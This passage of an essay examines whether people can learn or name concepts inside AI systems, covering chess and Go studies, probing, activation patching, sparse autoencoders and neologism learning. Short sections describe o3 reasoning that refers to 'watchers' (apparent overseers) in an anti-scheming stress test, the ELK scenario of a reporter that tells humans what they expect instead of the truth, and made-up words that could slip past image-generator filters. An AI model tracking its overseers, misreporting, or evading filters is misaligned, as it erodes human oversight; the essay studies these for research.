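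The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who learned from random AlphaZero puzzles. Schut and colleagues did make this comparison with networks, where it mattered because lessons about one concept also improved play in general. They explain that they omitted it with the grandmasters because the players' time was limited and they preferred to test as many concepts as possible. The comparison need not require a separate group, though. Each player could study two concepts and be tested on four. Their results on the two untaught concepts would show how much of the gain came from practice or priming. The experiment would have to be bigger. If the whole gain of 0.85 came from learning specific concepts and individual results varied as little as the published totals allow, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would require about 28 taught and 28 untaught concepts.

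AlphaZero also supplied the right answers, so the grandmasters improved at agreeing with AlphaZero, whose choices they had just studied in phase 2. This is a smaller problem in chess than elsewhere, because AlphaZero is much stronger than any human and agreeing with it is usually a good idea. But a player could agree more often by picking up its habits, such as giving less weight to the value of the pieces, without learning any of the concepts. A different strong program could check whether the moves in phase 3 were better or only more like AlphaZero's. At the container port, nobody has a second system and the results take ten days to appear, so planners who learned to imitate the system could not easily tell whether they had also copied its mistakes.

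Another check would be to compare the puzzles that grandmasters and student networks still missed after the same lesson, much as Biederman and Shiffrar compared the errors of beginners and professional chick sexers. If the grandmasters missed the same puzzles as a network, they would probably have learned something similar. The comparison has to use the student networks because AlphaZero's answers are correct by definition here, so it has no errors to compare.

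### Go players after AlphaGo

Four players and a hundred puzzles are too few to settle much. Professional Go offers more evidence, because players have been learning from superhuman programs for years and their games are recorded. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They used the Go program KataGo to compare the player's chances of winning after each move with the chances after the best move. KataGo's estimates are unreliable for rings of stones, but these rarely occur in ordinary games. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

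Players also began to leave known paths earlier. In each game there is a first move that makes the sequence so far different from every earlier game in the records. As games accumulate, this move should come later and later, but after AlphaGo it started to come sooner. Shin and colleagues estimated how the quality of a move depended on whether it was this novel move and on whether the game took place after superhuman AI appeared. After adjusting for the player and the move number, the result was

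quality = 0.60 × after − 0.61 × novel + 0.52 × after × novel,

where "after" and "novel" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Before superhuman AI, then, a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse (0.61 − 0.52). Novelty had almost stopped being costly, although novel moves were still no better than the rest.

The players might simply have memorised what the programs do, which is the human version of stored answers. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

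- About 60 per cent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of these moves rose too.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had entered a sequence that nobody had played before, yet play also improved between moves 21 and 50.
- Players gave better replies when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommended moves, where a memorised sequence would have been no help.

Together, these results make pure memorisation very unlikely, though copying still accounts for part of the change. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, since 2017, human Go players have steeply increased how often they choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor. It suggests that people copy the program's solutions and keep using them.

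Shin and colleagues mainly compare periods, so something else that changed in 2016 might explain their result. A natural experiment makes this less likely. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while their peers outside did. The same review reports that Choi and colleagues found move quality fairly stable until a free program appeared early in 2017, after which it rose by two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more. So players probably improved by studying with a program, not just by seeing AlphaGo's games.

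This is better evidence of transfer than the grandmaster study because it includes many more players, new positions and something like a control group. But it doesn't identify what the players learned. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged people to break with tradition, which a player can do without acquiring a new concept. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that the programs are now used throughout serious study, for teaching and for reviewing games. Players who check every game with a program may get better at using concepts they already had. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* points out that changes in Go openings also look less alien when compared with the longer history of the game.

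That paper also raises the question of when a machine's strategies persist among people, and describes games as a rare example of human problem-solving that machine discoveries have shaped. The grandmaster study ended with phase 3, so it provides no evidence about persistence. Any effect of priming should wear off within weeks, but grandmasters who learned a concept should still be able to use it a year later, and perhaps to teach it to students who have never seen AlphaZero's examples.

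### When teaching fails

Humans may still be able to learn the five concepts that showed no improvement, because four puzzles in each phase are too few to detect learning reliably. Suppose a lesson raises a grandmaster's chance of solving each puzzle from 25 to 50 per cent. The number solved will still stay the same or fall 34 per cent of the time by chance. If the grandmasters learned all 13 concepts this well, we should expect four or five to show no improvement. The results are therefore compatible with the grandmasters having learned every concept, but also with their having learned only to distrust natural moves.

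A bigger experiment would reduce the role of luck, but a clear failure would still have several possible causes. The vector might not stand for any concept, the prototypes might be badly chosen, or the lesson might be too short. Schut and colleagues gave the players a fixed amount of time. They think the players could have gained deeper insights with more time, or by trying their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. John Roycroft's failure to master the two-bishop endgame by studying perfect play was just as hard to interpret.

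A transfer test with human learners would also miss any concepts that humans could never learn, so evaluators will find the concepts closest to human ones. Schut and colleagues chose world-class players because they thought that only experts at the limits of human knowledge could learn concepts just beyond it. An expert's failure would be more informative than a beginner's, but experts also have strong habits, and the larger gains among younger Go players suggest that the strongest players don't always learn new concepts best.

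If another network learns a concept from a set of examples, and people repeatedly fail to learn from the same examples while succeeding with others, the examples aren't causing the failure. Schut and colleagues used earlier copies of AlphaZero as students, with the same design and much of the same training, so the result would be more convincing if a network with a different design also learned the concept. Even then, people might be failing only because the concept is useless without calculating fifteen moves ahead. The child in Edward's example, who has every concept needed to understand a forced checkmate but still can't follow it, would fail this test in the same way as a child who lacked one of the concepts.

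## What inspecting a network adds to its behaviour

If people can't learn from a system's examples, the system may have a concept that is hard to teach or no concept at all. Evaluators who can inspect the network have another way to find out which is true.

Suppose three small programs each receive two digits and answer whether their sum is odd or even. The first adds the digits and checks the result. The second checks whether each digit is odd or even and compares the two answers. The third looks up the pair in a table of 100 stored answers, like a tiny version of Block's lookup machine. The programs agree on every input, so no test of their answers can tell them apart. But only the first computes the sum, so it is the only one in which an engineer can change the sum. If the engineer pauses it after it has added 3 and 4 and changes the 7 to an 8, its answer changes from "odd" to "even".

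Reading the numbers inside a program is not enough to draw this distinction. All three programs hold the two digits somewhere, and a linear probe that gives each digit a weight of 1 can read the sum from them perfectly. The probe would therefore recover the sum even from the lookup table, but this would show only that the sum is easy to calculate from the input. Researchers need to compare a probe's results with those of a probe given only the input, and then change the activations to see whether the behaviour changes.

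### Familiar concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for concepts that chess players already have in AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games. They expressed each concept as a formula that gives every position a number. Some formulas came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written functions for things like king safety, and the team wrote another 116. One of the simplest gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise.

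In "Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero", researchers took positions from 100,000 human games. For each concept, they trained a probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others, at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's million training steps. They also ran the probes on the raw input and on the untrained network to tell what training had added.

For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps. From then on, accuracy rose steeply across roughly the first ten of the network's 20 layers and levelled off in the later ones. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning from a few familiar concepts. The number and type of pieces began to matter within 2,000 steps, while king safety and mobility became important much later. By about 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to the ones beginners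 learn.

Before he saw these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, judged games between versions from different stages of training. He thought the version from 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of what pieces are worth and the version from 32,000 steps had a solid one. The later version won all 100 of their games. In this case, an expert's judgement of the play largely matched what was found by probing the activations.

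The probes left much unexplained. One Stockfish concept, the imbalance between the two sides' pieces, was readable in early layers but not in the last one, and it contributed almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's evaluation. The network may contain this information without using it to evaluate positions. Because accuracy levelled off around layer ten, the later layers must be doing something that the list of concepts doesn't cover, perhaps choosing a move or computing features that nobody thought to look for. The team also split the activations into parts without specifying any concepts in advance, and most of the parts in later layers remain unexplained. These layers are an obvious place to look for unstated concepts, but the unexplained parts may only help select moves.

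Even a successful probe may have found something slightly different from the human concept. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst errors of their probe for Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 cases where the probe rated White's position far higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its formula doesn't have to account for the next capture. AlphaZero's network does have to account for it, because AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange. The probe had found a quantity similar to Stockfish's score but with a little look-ahead included, and its average accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

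### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level without search. They looked for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are squares where a knight is hard to drive away. Their best probes were about 85 per cent accurate in the early layers. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing. They concluded that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

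Another possible explanation is that, so close to the output, the network is mostly selecting a move and no longer needs to keep information about outposts. The high scores in early layers are also less impressive than they look, because those layers are close to the board description, and a probe may be able to read a knight's position directly from them. A concept could still be present in the later layers in a form that a linear probe can't read. Lomasov and colleagues tried a more flexible neural probe, but it did worse than the linear ones even where those worked well, which suggests that it had too few examples to learn from.

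Lomasov and colleagues also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns, so memorised openings are little help. Strong players labelled 40 positions for each concept. The accuracy of probes trained on ordinary chess fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent for outposts when they were tested on these positions. The researchers report a general drop of 10 to 20 per cent and take this as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. In their table, however, the drop ranges from about 1 to 12 percentage points and averages less than 8.

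A fall of this size may be due more to the probes than to the network. The probes were trained on ordinary positions and may have picked up incidental features of them. For several concepts, probes trained only on Chess960 did even worse. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to interpret, but a probe trained on at most 40 examples of a concept would probably do badly anyway.

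### Changing an activation

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, went beyond probing to test whether the network in Leela Chess Zero considers future moves even with the tree search turned off. Leela's network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so they could change the activations for one square at a time.

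In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If Leela finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, something about the rook's later move should already be present when it chooses the knight move. They tested this with a method called activation patching:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives to the right move.
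2. Make a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affects Leela's choice but hardly affects the choice of a weaker network. Run the network again and save its activations.
3. Return to the original puzzle, but in one layer replace the activations for one square with the saved ones.
4. Let the network finish and see how much less likely the right move has become.

In layer 10, patching the square where White's *next* move would land reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. The log odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the right move, so this reduction is enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most damaging of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would lower a probability of 50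 per cent to 37 per cent.

They then found a part of layer 12 that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. Setting just one of its 4,096 numbers to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, while setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect. The whole network has about 1.5 million numbers of this kind. A probe could also identify White's next move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network.

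Replacing activations can mislead, because it may put a network in a state that no real position would produce, and the network may play badly for that reason alone. The comparisons with other squares and other activations make this unlikely here. Memorised answers also don't explain the results well, since a table of best moves would not have to include information about the move after next, stored on that move's own square.

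These results weaken the test of turning off the search to see whether the network still ranks a startling move first. Leela's network does some calculation internally, so a startling move from the network alone may still come from small-scale search rather than from an unstated concept.

Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles, followed only one line of play in each and did not work out Leela's full procedure. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves. Probes could still read the seventh move, though not at all accurately. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, and found that disrupting the squares needed for one line often made Leela choose the other. This is closer to comparing options than to following a single memorised sequence.

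Cruz's findings on the opponent's moves show why probes and interventions can give different results. Probes could decode these moves from Leela's activations, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect unless one of White's moves landed on the same square. Leela may use the information indirectly or not at all.

Interventions are harder to plan for a concept nobody can state, because researchers have to predict what will change. But they can make a prediction without describing the concept. For example, they could take one of the vectors that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero and remove it from the activations. If the vector represents a concept, AlphaZero should stop finding the unusual moves in new prototype positions but still play normally elsewhere.

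### Correct moves that Leela doesn't play

A system can also contain the right answer but give the wrong one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela would play at each layer if the later layers added nothing. They found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not.

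Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead seemed to be working. In 97 per cent of the puzzles, Leela's value output scored the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move it chose. Most of the correct moves began a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general preference for safe play in the last layers overrides the solution. To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

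The shift seems to have done more than uncover hidden solutions, because with it Leela also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the broader set that no layer had solved. Making a chess program bolder will help with puzzles in general, since so many of them are solved by a sacrifice. Still, the intermediate layers and the value output are good evidence that Leela had often found the move it didn't play.

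A failure may not show that a system lacks a concept. When KataGo ignores a threatened ring of stones, its network might contain no correct assessment of the ring, or an intermediate layer might contain one that later layers override. The moves would be the same in both cases. Evaluators could use patching and probing to find out which it is, and each case would probably need a different repair.

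### Different ways to split the same activations

Leela's look-ahead was easier to find because the researchers knew what a future move was. To find something unfamiliar, researchers often let a program divide the activations into features. A common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them.

The trouble is that more than one dictionary may do the job. Suppose the port's system has two activations, and for one container they are (3, 2). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds them as

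3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1).

Another, with (1, 0) and (1, 1), rebuilds them as

1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1).

Both dictionaries describe the same network exactly, and both use two directions. If (1, 0) stands for "refrigerated" and (0, 1) for "leaves early", the first dictionary describes a combination of familiar concepts. The second contains a feature for something that is refrigerated and leaves early, which an evaluator might take for a new concept.

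In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. With about 131,000 features in each dictionary, only 30 per cent were shared between runs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Xiangchen Song and colleagues, who were more optimistic, argued the same year that researchers should aim for consistent features. With suitable design choices, they reported an average match of 0.80 between runs, where 1 would be perfect.

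A feature that turns up in run after run is better evidence of a concept than one that turns up once. But a missing feature doesn't prove that the concept is absent, since that run may have split it into several features or merged it with something else. A change in output after an intervention isn't conclusive either, because pushing the activations in almost any direction may change the output. At the port, comparing the effect of (1, 1) with the separate effects of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be more informative. If the joint effect is the sum of the two, the extra feature isn't needed to explain it.

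Separate training runs can also produce different networks. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the resulting networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a popular chess opening. Two of the networks gave one standard reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave a similar probability to the main alternative. A concept found in one network may therefore be specific to that training run, even if the method for finding it is completely reliable.

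### Concepts that a language model can put into words

Even a stable feature has no label. People usually look at the inputs that activate it most and guess what those inputs have in common, which is the same task the port's planners failed at. This problem can be partly avoided with language models, because their outputs are words.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make a model more likely to output a particular word, either immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works as follows. Let **h** be the activations at some layer. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in **h** would change the activations in the last layer, and average this over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, *J*. Then

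word scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J***h**)),

where norm rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's usual step for turning its last activations into word scores, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Taking an average matters because it picks out what the model could say in many contexts, and not just what it is about to say in this one.

Anthropic, which published the work in July, tested the lens mostly on its own model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When prompted with "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the model's middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time.

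Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these word directions can account for. It never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, but it has an outsized effect on what the model reports. They split ordinary concept vectors into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and tried to use each part to change which item the model said it was thinking of. The part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the part outside it.

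### What lies outside the J-space

The model certainly uses some of what lies outside the J-space. In one experiment, it continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, so it had to keep track of how many characters each line contained. It broke the lines in about the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the line breaks did not move. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

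The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare this with people, who recognise faces and keep their balance without being aware of how. Their comparison suggests looking for a machine's version of the chick sexer's skill in the activations outside the J-space. But being outside the J-space doesn't make something a concept that people can't state. For example, the model can use a character count without putting it into words, even though people can easily state that concept.

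Gurnee and colleagues found that the features outside the J-space are mostly low-level ones for grammar and bookkeeping. This is some evidence against a large hidden store of alien ideas, although it depends on a dictionary of features and is subject to the problems of that method. The lens can also miss unstated concepts, because it has one direction for each item in the model's vocabulary, typically a word or part of a word, and so has no label for a concept that has no word. Such a concept might show up as several loosely related words, or not at all.

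The researchers had a milder form of this problem with small numbers. Swapping number words often didn't change the model's answers. They say the model may do this arithmetic outside the J-space, or may represent small numbers in a way that doesn't match the directions for the words. If the lens can't be used to tell which explanation is right for the number three, it can hardly show that the rest of the activations contain no unfamiliar concepts.

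### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

A human word can also be the nearest match for something that isn't quite what people mean by it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center explain why this could be hard to detect. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor works out what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there, the predictor's activations might contain the information that it has gone.

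The engineers therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read those activations and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these cases:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and reports it.
- A human simulator works out what a person looking at the camera would believe, and reports that.

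They disagree only when the person would be wrong, and those cases are either missing from the training data or mislabelled. The problem resembles the choice between GREEN and GRUE before midnight, except that no later observation will settle this one, because nobody can look in the vault and correct the label.

Translation is harder if the predictor has nothing that corresponds to a diamond. It might model the room using an unfamiliar physics, in which case there would be no single fact about the diamond to translate. Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a training method that would work even in the worst case, and they could describe a way for every method they considered to fail. This doesn't mean that such failures are common. McGrath and colleagues could read many human concepts from a network that had never been trained on human games, which suggests that a network's categories often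 match ours fairly well.

But their probe for Stockfish's score is a small real example of a mismatch. They noticed it only because they could calculate Stockfish's score for every position and compare, whereas in the vault nobody has the right answers for the cases that matter.

Evaluators are even worse off when they can't state the concept. Christiano, Cotra and Xu start from a question that people can ask, even if they may be unable to check the answer. The planners at the port don't know what question to ask, so they have no labels for training a reporter.

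### A biomarker for Alzheimer's disease

Inspecting a network has sometimes given people a question to investigate. In January 2026 the AI company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported on a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. They studied its internal workings and found that it relied heavily on the fragments' lengths, which they describe as a new class of biomarker.

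Cancer researchers were already using fragment length in blood tests, so by the standard applied to the port's system, it is a familiar concept in a new use. It is also much easier to check than a direction in a network's activations. Fragment length might reflect how a clinic stored its blood samples, just as the X-ray networks picked up how hospitals took their images. Another laboratory can find out by measuring the fragments in samples from different clinics, without using the network.

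## What the system's own words can show

Fragment length already has a name, so another laboratory can check it. When evaluators have no name for what guides a system, a language model might be able to supply one, or even a definition. The port's planners would like to ask their system what its placements have in common. But a fluent answer might only be a plausible guess, so they would also need a way to check it.

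### The case for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need to invent words for machine concepts. They assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently, and expect even seemingly shared concepts to differ. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That name encourages people to think the unit works like their own concept of sentiment, whereas a new word would remind them to look for differences.

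New words also offer a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to be useful, while "thing" is too general to convey much. Hewitt and colleagues think words for a network's concepts would fall between a full account of its calculations, which is too detailed, and a test score, which is too coarse. Words can also be combined, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

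One objection is that people can already describe any concept if they use enough words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that the descriptions would be too cumbersome to use. This is a large concession, because if the objection is right, machine concepts are unstated only in the sense that nobody has a short word for them yet. Hewitt and colleagues also accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, which was the problem with "gloobish".

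Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman systems to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, while others expect it to close as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo may have had a general concept behind move 37 that people still don't understand, but Fan Hui could partly explain the move the day it was played.

In one of their first experiments, researchers taught Google's model Gemma a word for what it rates as a good answer. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its answers, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. A request for a "not good" tiramisu recipe produced a refusal, and Gemma tended to give refusals low scores. The word therefore helped to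 reveal something about how Gemma scores answers, but people can easily state it in ordinary English.

### Teaching a model a word and asking what it means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed this into a way of getting definitions from a model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The method works as follows:

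1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary and give it the embedding of an unrelated existing word.
2. Take ordinary questions and add "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. Pair each question with an answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
3. Adjust the new embedding until the model favours the first kind of answer. Leave the rest of the model unchanged.
4. Ask the model what the word means.
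5. In new questions, replace the word with the model's definition, and measure whether the model behaves as it did with the word.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tried the method on another model. They write the quantity that step 3 reduces as

loss = −log σ(β[log(*p*(*c*)/*p*(*r*)) − log(*p*₀(*c*)/*p*₀(*r*))]) − log σ(β[log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)]).

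Here *c* is the answer that shows the concept and *r* is the one that doesn't. The model gives an answer probability *p* with the current embedding and *p*₀ before training, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The first term falls as the model prefers *c* to *r* more strongly than it did before training. The second falls as *c* becomes more likely, which stops the model from making both answers less likely.

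Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven kinds of answer on a small version of Gemma, with 2,100 examples for each, and tested them on 100 new questions. They scored each word or definition by

gap closed = (result − ordinary behaviour) / (training examples − ordinary behaviour).

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 787 words and the short training examples averaged 90. A word that brings the average down to 381 closes 58 per cent of the gap, (381 − 787) / (90 − 787).

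| Kind of answer | New word | Definition | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The definitions' average of 83 per cent is impressive, since nobody had trained Gemma on descriptions of these words. But Gemma didn't write the definitions alone. It answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the answers into one instruction. Gemma's answers about the "like" word were full of "like", and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected this. If so, part of that definition came from an outside observer of Gemma's behaviour, and the port's planners are already in that position.

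The definition with the highest score is a bad one. The researchers had created the wrong answers by asking for factual errors and fatal flaws, but the definition asks for random words, strings of characters, misspellings and incomplete sentences. It scored 127 per cent because gibberish also counts as a wrong answer. Step 5 can therefore show that a definition produces the right score without showing that it describes the right behaviour. Comparing the answers question by question would probably have revealed the difference.

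The "wrong" word has a further problem, because the questionnaire asked for a definition and, in the same message, for a wrong answer, which is what the word stands for. A model that had learned the word perfectly might therefore reply with a false definition.

### Words that steer a model but look wrong to people

Hewitt and colleagues also asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word it had learned for single-sentence answers, and it suggested "lack", among others. When they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not learned the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect models in a way that people would not expect.

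Gemma's explanation was useless, however. It described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". So a model can produce a word that works and a false explanation of why it works.

Some of the other odd synonyms may come from the method. For the "like" word, Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The researchers had started that word from the embedding of "single", so these may be synonyms for "single". They had started the word for short answers from "accurate", and Gemma produced "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Asking for "an accurate answer" closes 27 per cent of the gap, although "accurate" was meant to be neutral. Finding out how much the synonyms reveal would require comparing them with unrelated adjectives. Not every synonym works, since asking for "a record answer" left Gemma's answers at 42.8 sentences.

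Park and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation. They used Mistral 7B and started their words from "general". For their short-answer word, Mistral gave the synonyms "brief", "succinct", "momentary" and "fleeting", none of which has much to do with "general". The model had evidently picked up something from the training, although the last two synonyms are about time, not length. Using the word cut the average answer from 303 words to 53.

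For a word that meant answers suitable for children, Mistral also invented terms, including "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It explained the second as "making things simple and easy to understand for everyone". Park and colleagues suspect Mistral was trying to write the new word and got confused, because it had seen the word only in questions, never in answers. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a later method that also trains the numbers the model uses to produce the new word, and includes several forms of question. This should make it easier to test whether a model can use a word as well as respond to it.

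In all these definition tests, the researchers knew the concept in advance. They came closer to testing an unstated concept when they trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. People can define the word by referring to Gemini, but can't easily say what the answers have in common. Gemma succeeded 67 per cent of the time with the trained word and 28 per cent with only a few examples in the prompt. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether this word worked, alone and in combination with others, but not whether Gemma could define it.

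The port's planners could try something similar by training a word on descriptions of good and bad placements. The language model's definition of the word would then describe what that model had learned from the examples, which might not be what guides the port's system. The planners would have to test the definition by using it to predict new placements, ideally ones where their own best rules disagree with the definition.

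### The hidden words of DALL-E 2

Some systems seem to have invented words without any such training. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often produced gibberish when people asked for pictures containing text. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis (2022) fed some of this gibberish back in as prompts. The phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which had appeared when they asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, tended to produce birds. Another phrase, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", tended to produce insects, and a prompt that joined the two with "eating" produced pictures of birds eating insects.

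The researcher Benjamin Hilton soon replied that the meanings were not stable. When he added "3D render" to the supposed phrase for insects, he got images of sea-related things. The phrase for birds gave more consistent results, but DALL-E 2 may have been responding to fragments of familiar words. It splits text into pieces, and the pieces "apo" and "plo" also begin Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names for the swift and weaver families.

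Raphaël Millière (2022) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* that people can build such words on purpose. "Uccoisegeljaros", which he assembled from pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, also produces pictures of birds. This makes a private vocabulary a much less likely explanation of the original phrases. Those phrases could still get around a filter that blocks certain words, whether or not they express a new concept.

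### Strange words in a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate text before they answer. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reproduces some odd passages of this text from OpenAI's model o3. The model repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions", "vantage" and "watchers", often where their ordinary meanings made little sense. "Watchers" often seems to mean people who might be checking on the model.

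These words are more interesting than DALL-E 2's gibberish because they recur while the model is working on a task. But "watchers" would be a new name for a familiar concept. Other words may be verbal habits that training never removed, since OpenAI avoids grading the reasoning text, and repeating a word out of habit doesn't show that the model has acquired a new concept.

A word in stable use should contribute the same meaning to different sentences. It should combine with "not", "two" or "yesterday" as other words of its kind do, and it should still refer to the same thing when the style of the request changes. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" partly passes this test, while the phrase for insects does badly.

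*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) contains a simple test of this sort. The researchers took a small model that handles text and images, taught it embeddings for "wug" and its plural, "wugs", and had it continue sentences that differed only in a number. After "Today I fed one hungry" it wrote "wug", and after "Today I fed three hungry" it wrote "wugs". In one of the published examples, the model wrongly ended the sentence where it needed the plural. These examples come from the best of several training runs, so they show what is possible rather than typical. The test also involves a very familiar concept, the contrast between one and many.

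A test for o3 would have to show that the strange words affect its reasoning. Researchers could stop the model partway through a task, replace "watchers" with "evaluators" and let it continue. If the two words mean roughly the same thing, the model should carry on much as before, whereas replacing "watchers" with "gardeners" should disrupt the reasoning more. Nobody knows what to substitute for "overshadow", but researchers could remove it and see whether the answers change. They could also check whether people who have read a hundred uses of the word can predict where the next one will occur.

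### Defining a concept without being able to use it

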